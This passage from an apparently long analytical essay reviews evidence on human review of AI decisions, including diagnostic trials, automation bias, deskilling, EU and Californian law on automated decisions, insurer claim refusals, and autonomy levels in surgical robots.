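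One possible explanation is that the doctors didn't know how to get good answers from GPT-4. The researchers had refined their own prompt, while 14 of the 50 doctors had used the model once or never. Later trials therefore changed how doctors and models worked together. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 customised to collaborate on diagnosis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, then let them revise their answers after seeing a model's answers with citations. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomised 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases with or without a suggestion from GPT-5. Participants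 succeeded if the right diagnosis was among their top three.

| Trial | Model | Doctors without it | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout, with a search tool | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 88% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

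The rows aren't comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. The 88% covers only the 192 dermatology questions for which three doctors had rated the model's citations. The model clearly helped the doctors in the three later trials, but in all four trials the doctors using it scored lower than the model alone.

In the kidney trial, most of the loss came from doctors ignoring good advice. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, but the doctors corrected only 85 of them. In the 69 cases where the doctor's first answer was right and GPT-5's suggestion was wrong, only one doctor's answer changed to a wrong one. The doctors would have scored higher if they had been less sceptical of its advice.

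Doctors and models can also make the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o, an older model, raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, and doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time. The difference could be due to chance. The 38.8% rate suggests that doctors would make many of the assistant's errors anyway, and a reviewer is unlikely to catch those however carefully she looks.

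All of these trials used written or simulated cases, which favour the model. Someone had already chosen the relevant facts or scripted a patient who would supply them, whereas in practice finding those facts is a large part of a doctor's job. A doctor in a clinic might notice that a patient is short of breath or doesn't understand the question. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding from their trial that models should diagnose without oversight. The trials suggest that a doctor adds little accuracy when she and the model have the same information, so the case for her review depends heavily on what she can find out that the model can't.

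GPT-4 did help doctors decide how to manage patients' care, where there is often no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a study of 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored higher on these decisions than those without it.

### Why reviewers miss errors and add new ones

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, is the best-known reason human reviewers may not improve decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard risk categories. They saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most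 experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as suggestive rather than conclusive, and radiologists might be more careful with real patients.

Evidence that seems to support a machine's answer can make reviewers more likely to accept its errors. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where a doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the model's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The samples are small, but the difference is very large. Doctors also adopted the model's correct answers more often when a citation seemed to support them (77% of the time, compared with 34% when none did). On balance the doctors gained, because supported answers were usually right, but a reviewer who relies on citations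 is most likely to miss an error that comes with a convincing source.

Reviewers also overrule machines that are right. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) paid online workers to predict how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. Workers who saw a statistical model's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score did. The score also pushed their estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), also by Green and Chen, added decisions about loans and found that people could not reliably judge either their own accuracy or the score's. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to when she should overrule. The participants were online workers rather than judges, but the probation officers whose overrides Huq discusses were professionals and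 had the same problem.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found in an online experiment that 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision fully. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendations, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. They were also less likely to intervene when a recommendation was especially bad. An institution might reasonably give people a veto to win their acceptance, but it should not count the veto as a safety measure.

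People who monitor automated systems have a different problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for faults and take control when necessary. The better the machine, the less practice the operator gets and the less she knows about what it is doing at any moment, so she is poorly prepared when she has to take over. For example, if a system makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions and a monitor watches 500 a day, she will see an error about once every four working weeks on average. She has to watch the other 9,999 decisions just as closely, because nothing marks the bad one in advance. A safety driver in an automated test car had this kind of job when the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

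Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse. The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who wants the job finished, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them. Software developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. If reviewers become less vigilant as errors become rarer, making a system more accurate also lowers the share of its errors that they catch. The decision rule doesn't account for this, because it treats the error rate and the share caught as separate numbers.

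Time pressure probably has a similar effect, although the evidence is less direct. Sánchez points out that heavy caseloads reduce vigilance and that people can hold only about four items in working memory, which limits how many diagnoses a hurried doctor can compare. A regulator who sets a minimum review time is still partly guessing, because this evidence doesn't show how much accuracy a reviewer loses if her time falls from ten minutes to one. The trial by Goh and colleagues doesn't show this either, because both groups had one hour.

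### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on a machine for long enough may become worse at the task. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

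Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

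The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 rather than 62), and adenomas are much rarer in younger people. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, which would miss differences within each group. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the medical AI researcher Venet Osmani warned against blaming AI alone.

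A heavier workload may instead explain the lower detection rate, since the study counted 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those that used it. A comparison group of doctors who had no AI during the same months would have helped to separate the effect of AI from that of workload. Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to its help. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

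*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. That final figure was not significantly different from the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

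The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors for longer, but it also had no comparison group, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Its results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies used different AI systems and measured slightly different things. Skill loss in colonoscopy therefore looks possible but unproven. Such a loss would matter most under a rule that relies on people to catch the machine's mistakes for decades, since future reviewers may never have done the work without the machine.

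### Whether better design would help

Defenders of human review can reply that these experiments tested badly designed review, because a doctor who has to invent her own prompts, or a worker who sees only a risk score, is unlikely to use the machine well. Some evidence supports this. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments differed in other ways too. *From Tool to Teammate* found a clear improvement with GPT-4, where Goh and colleagues had found almost none.

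But better design has mostly narrowed the gap between assisted doctors and the model alone, without closing it. There may also be a limit to what design can achieve. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and its reviewer 80% of the time, and she has no information that it lacks and can't tell which cases it gets wrong. Even with the best possible interface, she could do no better than accept every answer, which would add nothing. To improve on the system, she needs some way to recognise its errors, such as examining the patient herself or knowing that the software often fails on one kind of scan.

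*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives four conditions for effective oversight, and the doctors in the medical trials seem to have failed the one that requires knowing when to act. They had complete power over their final answers and presumably wanted them to be right, but they often didn't know which of the model's answers to accept. Giving reviewers that knowledge is much harder than giving them authority, which a law can do in a single sentence.

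The evidence on whether explanations from AI help people make better decisions is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit in the older experiments. In the newer ones, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive, as the citations did.

Training has mixed results too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. Because both groups had taken the course, the trial didn't measure how much the training helped. Sánchez reports that in another trial, doctors with such training were still misled when the model was wrong. Showing reviewers a particular system's past mistakes may be more useful than giving them a general warning that AI makes mistakes,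 but these trials did not compare the two.

Workload may be the easiest thing to change. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check selectively, by looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on students close to a grade boundary. They also wanted a clearer idea of their job and a chance to discuss cases with other reviewers. The study recorded what participants thought of these approaches but not how many errors each would catch.

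Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers before they tire, teaching them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate pauses before important actions, and maintaining their skill at the task itself. These proposals draw on decades of research on automation, but few have been tested in trials like the medical ones. An institution that adopts them could run its own trial, comparing the accuracy of its reviewers' final decisions with the accuracy of the system on its own.

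## Laws that require a human decision

Europe has two main laws on automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that software makes entirely on its own. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Neither law requires an institution to run a trial like the one described above. California has a narrower and stricter rule for health insurers, under which only a clinician may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

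### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement. The right doesn't cover automated film recommendations because their effect on a person is too small.

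An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An organisation can base such a decision on health data or other sensitive information only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

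The obvious way around Article 22 is to have a person sign the decision, so that it no longer looks solely automated. Wilson and colleagues think that the great majority of AI systems probably fall outside the article, which may leave people knowing very little about how those systems treat them. To address this, Europe's data protection authorities endorsed guidance in 2018 that counts a reviewer only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies the machine's results does not count. Nominal review should therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22, but a rejected applicant can rarely tell whether her review was nominal.

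The EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant in Germany, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that it just supplied information, while the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed one and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

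The judgment means that the legally important decision can occur when software analyses the case, one of the four stages of automation, even if a person at another company later makes the choice. It is less clear how closely a lender must follow the scores for this to apply. A bank that follows them 99% of the time surely draws strongly on them, but one that overrules them 30% of the time might not.

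Article 22 has not been amended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in its Digital Omnibus package, which would have let an organisation use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

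### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 concerns the design of a system rather than any single decision. A company that makes a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
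- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Baum and Laux note that Article 22 is commonly read as requiring a human in the loop, while Article 14 requires something closer to a human on the loop. Having someone sign every output would not satisfy Article 14 if the review were nominal. The AI Act does require humans in the loop for one use, identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two qualified people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

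An organisation that uses a high-risk system must have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that this is hard to enforce, because a regulator can see that someone was assigned and trained but can't see whether she would override a wrong answer. Two hospitals might show an inspector identical staff lists and training certificates, even if one hospital's overseers are careful and the other's accept everything.

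A system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is through product safety law. AI is high-risk if it is a product listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. The second is through its use. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including ranking job applicants, marking exams, scoring people's credit and deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

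A company can claim an exemption for a listed use if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts documents or tidies up work that a person has already finished. It can't claim the exemption if the system profiles people. Companies therefore have a reason to say that their software only assists and that a human decides. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, under the Commission's draft guidelines (open for consultation until June 2026), adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person can't overturn its output in practice.

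Nobody yet has to comply with Article 14. The duties for Annex III uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal nine days earlier, changed the timetable:

| Systems | Date the duties begin |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
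| Older systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

According to the regulation, the delay was due to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. The regulation left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but changed which systems the article will cover. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency will not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission can also relax the oversight requirement for some products where existing product law gives equal protection.

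The treatment of older systems may matter more. If a company has sold even one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A private employer could therefore buy a recruiting tool in 2029 that never had to satisfy Article 14, because the maker first sold it in November 2027. Companies update most AI systems often, so the reach of this exemption will depend heavily on which updates regulators treat as significant.

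### Refusals of medical treatment

Health insurance is a good test of these rules because insurers make many decisions and a wrong refusal can do serious harm. Annex III of the AI Act covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention a private insurer's decision to refuse a claim. It also covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits, but, as *AllotNet* notes, only when a public authority or someone acting on its behalf makes them. A patient whose private insurer refused her claim automatically would probably have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

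California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It applies when an insurer uses AI, an algorithm or any other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about groups. If a program predicts that most people need ten days of rehabilitation after a hip operation, the insurer can't use that prediction alone to stop paying on day eleven for a patient who has also had a stroke.

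Under the law, software can still refuse a claim for other reasons, such as the policy excluding the treatment. State law also doesn't apply to many large employers' health plans, which federal law governs, or to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the US government pays to cover older people.

An earlier case shows how little review a clinician's decision can involve. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to check whether a procedure matched the diagnosis on the claim. When they didn't match, a doctor had to sign the refusal. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, about two months' work for more than 70 full-time doctors.

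Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it helped the company pay doctors faster for routine tests, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. The last point is fair, since nobody went without a test because of PxDx, although some patients had to pay for one. Whether the software was AI matters less, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has not considered the patient's history, whatever program sent it, and SB 1120 applies to simple software too.

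UnitedHealth's nH Predict program estimates how long an older patient will need a nursing home or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued the company, alleging that it used these estimates to stop paying for ongoing care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only helps to plan care and that physicians make the coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria.

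According to the lawsuit, patients won more than 90% of their appeals against these refusals, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were mistaken. The people who appeal may well have the best cases, so the appeal results don't mean that 90% of all the refusals were wrong.

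In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith move on to evidence. UnitedHealth had told patients in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. A central question will probably be whether a physician who signs a refusal that follows the software's estimate has really made a decision.

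### Software may approve but only a person may refuse

SB 1120 is a *one-sided rule*, under which software may approve a request by itself but only a person may refuse it. Its explicit ban covers only denying, delaying or modifying care, although one sentence of the law reserves every decision about medical necessity for clinicians. Germany's data protection law similarly lets an insurer decide a claim automatically if it gives the customer what she asked for. The insurer may also apply fixed fee schedules automatically, but a customer who gets less than she claimed can then demand that a human intervene.

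The main argument for requiring human review only of refusals is that a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong approval. Suppose software approves 9,000 requests for treatment and marks 1,000 for refusal. A wrong refusal does $20,000 of harm to the patient, and a wrong approval wastes $3,000. A doctor's review costs $50 per request and catches half of the software's mistakes.

| | Software's error rate | Correct outputs she wrongly overturns | Harm she prevents per case | Harm she causes per case | Gain after her cost |
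|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing refusals | 10% | 5% | $1,000 | $135 | $815 |
| Reviewing approvals | 2% | 1% | $30 | $196 | −$216 |

With these numbers, reviewing the refusals is well worth it, but reviewing the approvals does more harm than good even if the doctor works for free, because each approval she wrongly overturns deprives a patient of treatment. Under the rule, most patients are approved immediately. It also saves the doctor time, because at 15 minutes per case she needs 250 hours to review the refusals and would need 2,500 to review everything.

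Insurers' incentives are another reason to single out refusals. An insurer loses money when it wrongly approves a claim, so it will look for those mistakes without a legal requirement, but when it wrongly refuses one, the patient bears most of the cost. The GDPR often lets patients ask for a human afterwards, which helps only those who ask. According to the ProPublica report, Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

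This reasoning depends on approvals being fairly harmless. An unnecessary scan mostly wastes money, and a doctor has already recommended it. But if software approved firearms licences, a wrong approval could get someone killed, so legislators would want people to review at least the doubtful approvals too. A one-sided rule fits best when a person asks for something for herself and most of the harm from a wrong approval falls on the institution.

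The weakness of a law that requires a human only for refusals is that the review can be nominal. By Cigna's own account, PxDx already worked much as such a law requires. The software paid claims automatically when the codes matched, and a doctor signed the refusals. The law can put a doctor between the software and the patient, but the doctor sees the software's conclusion with every case, and her employer saves money when she agrees with it. Experiments suggest that reviewers often accept a machine's mistakes even without that incentive.

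SB 1120 requires more than a signature. The clinician has to consider the patient's records, and state officials can inspect how an insurer uses its software. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time. A minimum would rule out the 1.2-second review, but a doctor could still leave a file open for five minutes while doing something else. A regulator would probably get better results by having independent doctors reassess a random sample of refused cases without seeing the first decision. If they would have approved 20% of them, the insurer's doctors are missing a lot of mistakes, however long they spend on each file.

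### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green, who co-wrote the experiments on risk scores and loans, thinks laws like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that an official may depart from the algorithm, and some require the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence mostly shows they can't.

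Green's second objection is that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that wrongly flags many honest claimants for fraud. If there is an oversight rule, the agency can say that a caseworker checks every flag instead of having to defend the software's error rate, and it can blame the caseworker if an innocent family loses its income. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the harm.

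The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, might have created the same problem. Wilson and colleagues point out that it excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies a reason to describe their products as having a human in the loop.

Before an agency could use an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify doing so and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. For example, an agency couldn't count caseworkers' review of fraud flags as a safeguard without evidence that caseworkers catch false flags.

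Defenders of oversight duties can reply that Green is describing bad oversight, which a well-written law already forbids. Baum and Laux argue that human oversight, as a legal concept, requires people who are actually prepared and able to intervene, so putting a person in the right position is not enough. Article 14 says that overseers must be aware of automation bias. In earlier work, Laux accepted that overseers will often be fallible or biased and proposed building institutions to check them, much as constitutions check officials. Defenders can also point out that most experiments tested people who review single predictions, not overseers who can shut down a whole system.

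These replies show that oversight can be worth having, but they don't answer Green's point about proof. Telling an overseer about automation bias doesn't make her resist it, and until someone measures her performance, a regulator can't distinguish the oversight that Baum and Laux describe from the kind that Green criticises. The two positions are compatible, since a law could require both human oversight and evidence that it works. Planting known mistakes among the refusals that an insurer's doctors review would provide such evidence. Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each refusal would almost certainly do badly.

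Green's proposal also has a drawback. While an agency gathers evidence and waits for approval, it keeps using its old process, which may be slower and less accurate than the algorithm. Before computers arrived, nobody had to prove that caseworkers or insurance doctors made good decisions. A fair test would therefore compare the algorithm, both alone and with its reviewers, to the people it would replace. Democratic approval also suits a welfare agency better than a private insurer, whose evidence a regulator would probably have to judge instead.

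## Robotic surgery

Most surgical robots make no decisions. Surgeons used the da Vinci robot for about 3.15 million operations in 2025, according to its maker, Intuitive. The surgeon sits at a console and watches the inside of the patient on a screen while the robot's arms copy the movements of her hands. Intuitive says that its latest model has over 10,000 times the computing power of an earlier one. The surgeon still controls the camera and the instruments, however, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. A law requiring a human would change nothing for the da Vinci, because it can't operate without one. Such a law would matter only for machines that choose or carry out part of an operation themselves.

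### Levels of surgical autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy in *Medical robotics* (2017) because medical robots had no equivalent of the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | A robot that copies hand movements on a smaller scale |
| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or restrains a tool that the surgeon controls throughout | A robot that resists if she pushes the tool outside a safe area |
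| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon starts | She marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | A robot that plans how to shape a bone for an artificial joint, then mills it |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
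| 5. Full autonomy | Performs entire operations with no human | A robotic surgeon, which in 2017 was science fiction |

At level 3, the surgeon is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the milling.

The bone-milling robot is a real product. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviews robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2015 to 2023 and places it at level 3. Of the 49 robots in the review, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The other two at level 3 are a robot that takes prostate biopsies and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants. The review's scale starts at level 1, so robots like the da Vinci are at level 1 rather than level 0. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 through a process in which the maker shows that a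 device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and Lee and colleagues warn that a chain of small changes could bring a much more complex robot into use this way.

Since that count, the clearest change has been in knee replacement. In March 2025 the FDA cleared a semi-autonomous robot from Monogram, which Zimmer Biomet then bought. That July, according to MedTech Dive, Monogram announced the first knee replacement in a patient by a fully autonomous robot with a saw, in a trial of 102 operations in India. Zimmer Biomet's *Three Things You Won’t Want to Miss* describes the version in trials as "surgeon-guided fully autonomous", and in November 2026 the company introduced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy" as a new category of technology (Zimmer Biomet, 2026). "Fully autonomous" seems to describe the sawing, since a robot at level 5 would need no surgeon to guide it.

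Robots that work on soft organs have changed less. The review *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* finds that robots for laparoscopy (surgery through small incisions) still mostly copy the surgeon's movements. Soft tissue is harder for a robot to track precisely than rigid bone because it changes shape when touched.

Experts also disagree about a machine's level. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone-milling robots at level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the cornea to correct eyesight. But those lasers follow a program the surgeon has set and make no medical decisions, so Yang and colleagues' definitions seem to put them nearer level 2. A hospital or regulator would learn more by asking which decisions a robot makes than by asking for its level.

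### How SRT-H works

The best-known attempt to automate soft-tissue surgery before 2025 was the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sewed together the cut ends of pigs' intestines. An early version needed a large incision and a lot of human guidance, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. In 2022 a newer version operated on four live pigs through small incisions, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that its stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons. That consistency may not make much difference to patients, though. A critic of the early version, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, pointed out that surgeons often join bowel with staplers, which take seconds.

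In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical published a more flexible system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to control a da Vinci robot during part of a gallbladder removal. The system learned by imitation from about 17 hours of recordings of people using the robot to operate on gallbladders from 34 dead pigs. In some recordings, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for instance by missing a grasp, then showed how to recover.

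*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how two models divide the work:

1. Every three seconds, a high-level model takes the five latest images from the camera inside the body. It produces the next instruction in plain English, such as "place second clip on left tube".
2. The same model predicts whether the robot needs to correct its position. If so, it adds a correction such as "move right arm to the right".
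3. A low-level model receives the correction if there is one, and otherwise the original instruction. It combines this with images from the main camera and from cameras on the robot's wrists, and produces about two seconds of arm movement.
4. The cycle repeats. The robot pauses whenever a person has to load a clip or change a tool.

Because the instructions are in English, a surgeon can follow what the system is about to do and correct it by speaking.

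The task had 17 steps, which included grasping the gallbladder, putting clips on the duct and the artery that connect it to the body, and cutting them. It did not include the rest of the operation, such as separating the gallbladder from the liver. SRT-H completed every step on all eight new pig gallbladders in the test. It also recovered from its own mistakes. The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier about to close on both tubes until the high-level model redirects it to one. That model chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was necessary 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction could do a great deal of harm if the blades are closing, but it may do little if the robot is still moving into position, because a new instruction comes three seconds later.

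In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved the instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer. Both made the clipping and cutting motions with tools that left the tissue intact, so that they could work on the same organs.

A 100% success rate over eight attempts is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Small failure rates also compound over a long operation. If each of 17 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 71% of the time.

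An organ on a table also doesn't bleed or move as the patient breathes. SRT-H still performed well when the researchers used red dye, but dye only changes how the tissue looks. A torn artery keeps filling the camera's view with blood while the patient's condition gets worse.

### Tests in living animals and people

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a learned system on live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of removing the appendix from four rabbits. A robot trained on these recordings then operated on four others. It completed the removal in three, including the final cut, which it made with an electric current. Each removal took between 15 and 34 seconds of robot control. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped the robot's arm at the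 start and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

The surgeon had placed the instruments and could take over at any moment. She also told the robot when to move from one phase to the next, such as from lifting the appendix to cutting it. The researchers had wanted software to do this, but its output matched the surgeon's decisions only 24.6% of the time. The robot could make the movements but couldn't reliably identify the stage of the operation.

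Robots had less autonomy in other recent animal work. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, surgeons removed kidneys from two live pigs while a robot moved the camera. The robot worked without intervention 90.8% of the time with an expert surgeon and 76.6% with a less experienced one. Surgeons operated the humanoid robots that removed pigs' gallbladders in July 2026, as Cockerill (2026) explains in *World First*, so headlines about those robots could easily mislead.

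Machines already operate on people by themselves where the target stays still or is easy to track. Examples include lasers that cut the cornea, robots that mill bone, and radiosurgery machines that direct a planned dose of radiation at a target in the brain. Machines that cut soft organs are mostly still being tested on animals.

### Four decisions in one operation

A 78-year-old woman might have a painful gallstone attack every few months. Removing her gallbladder would involve at least four decisions, and the case for requiring a human is different for each.

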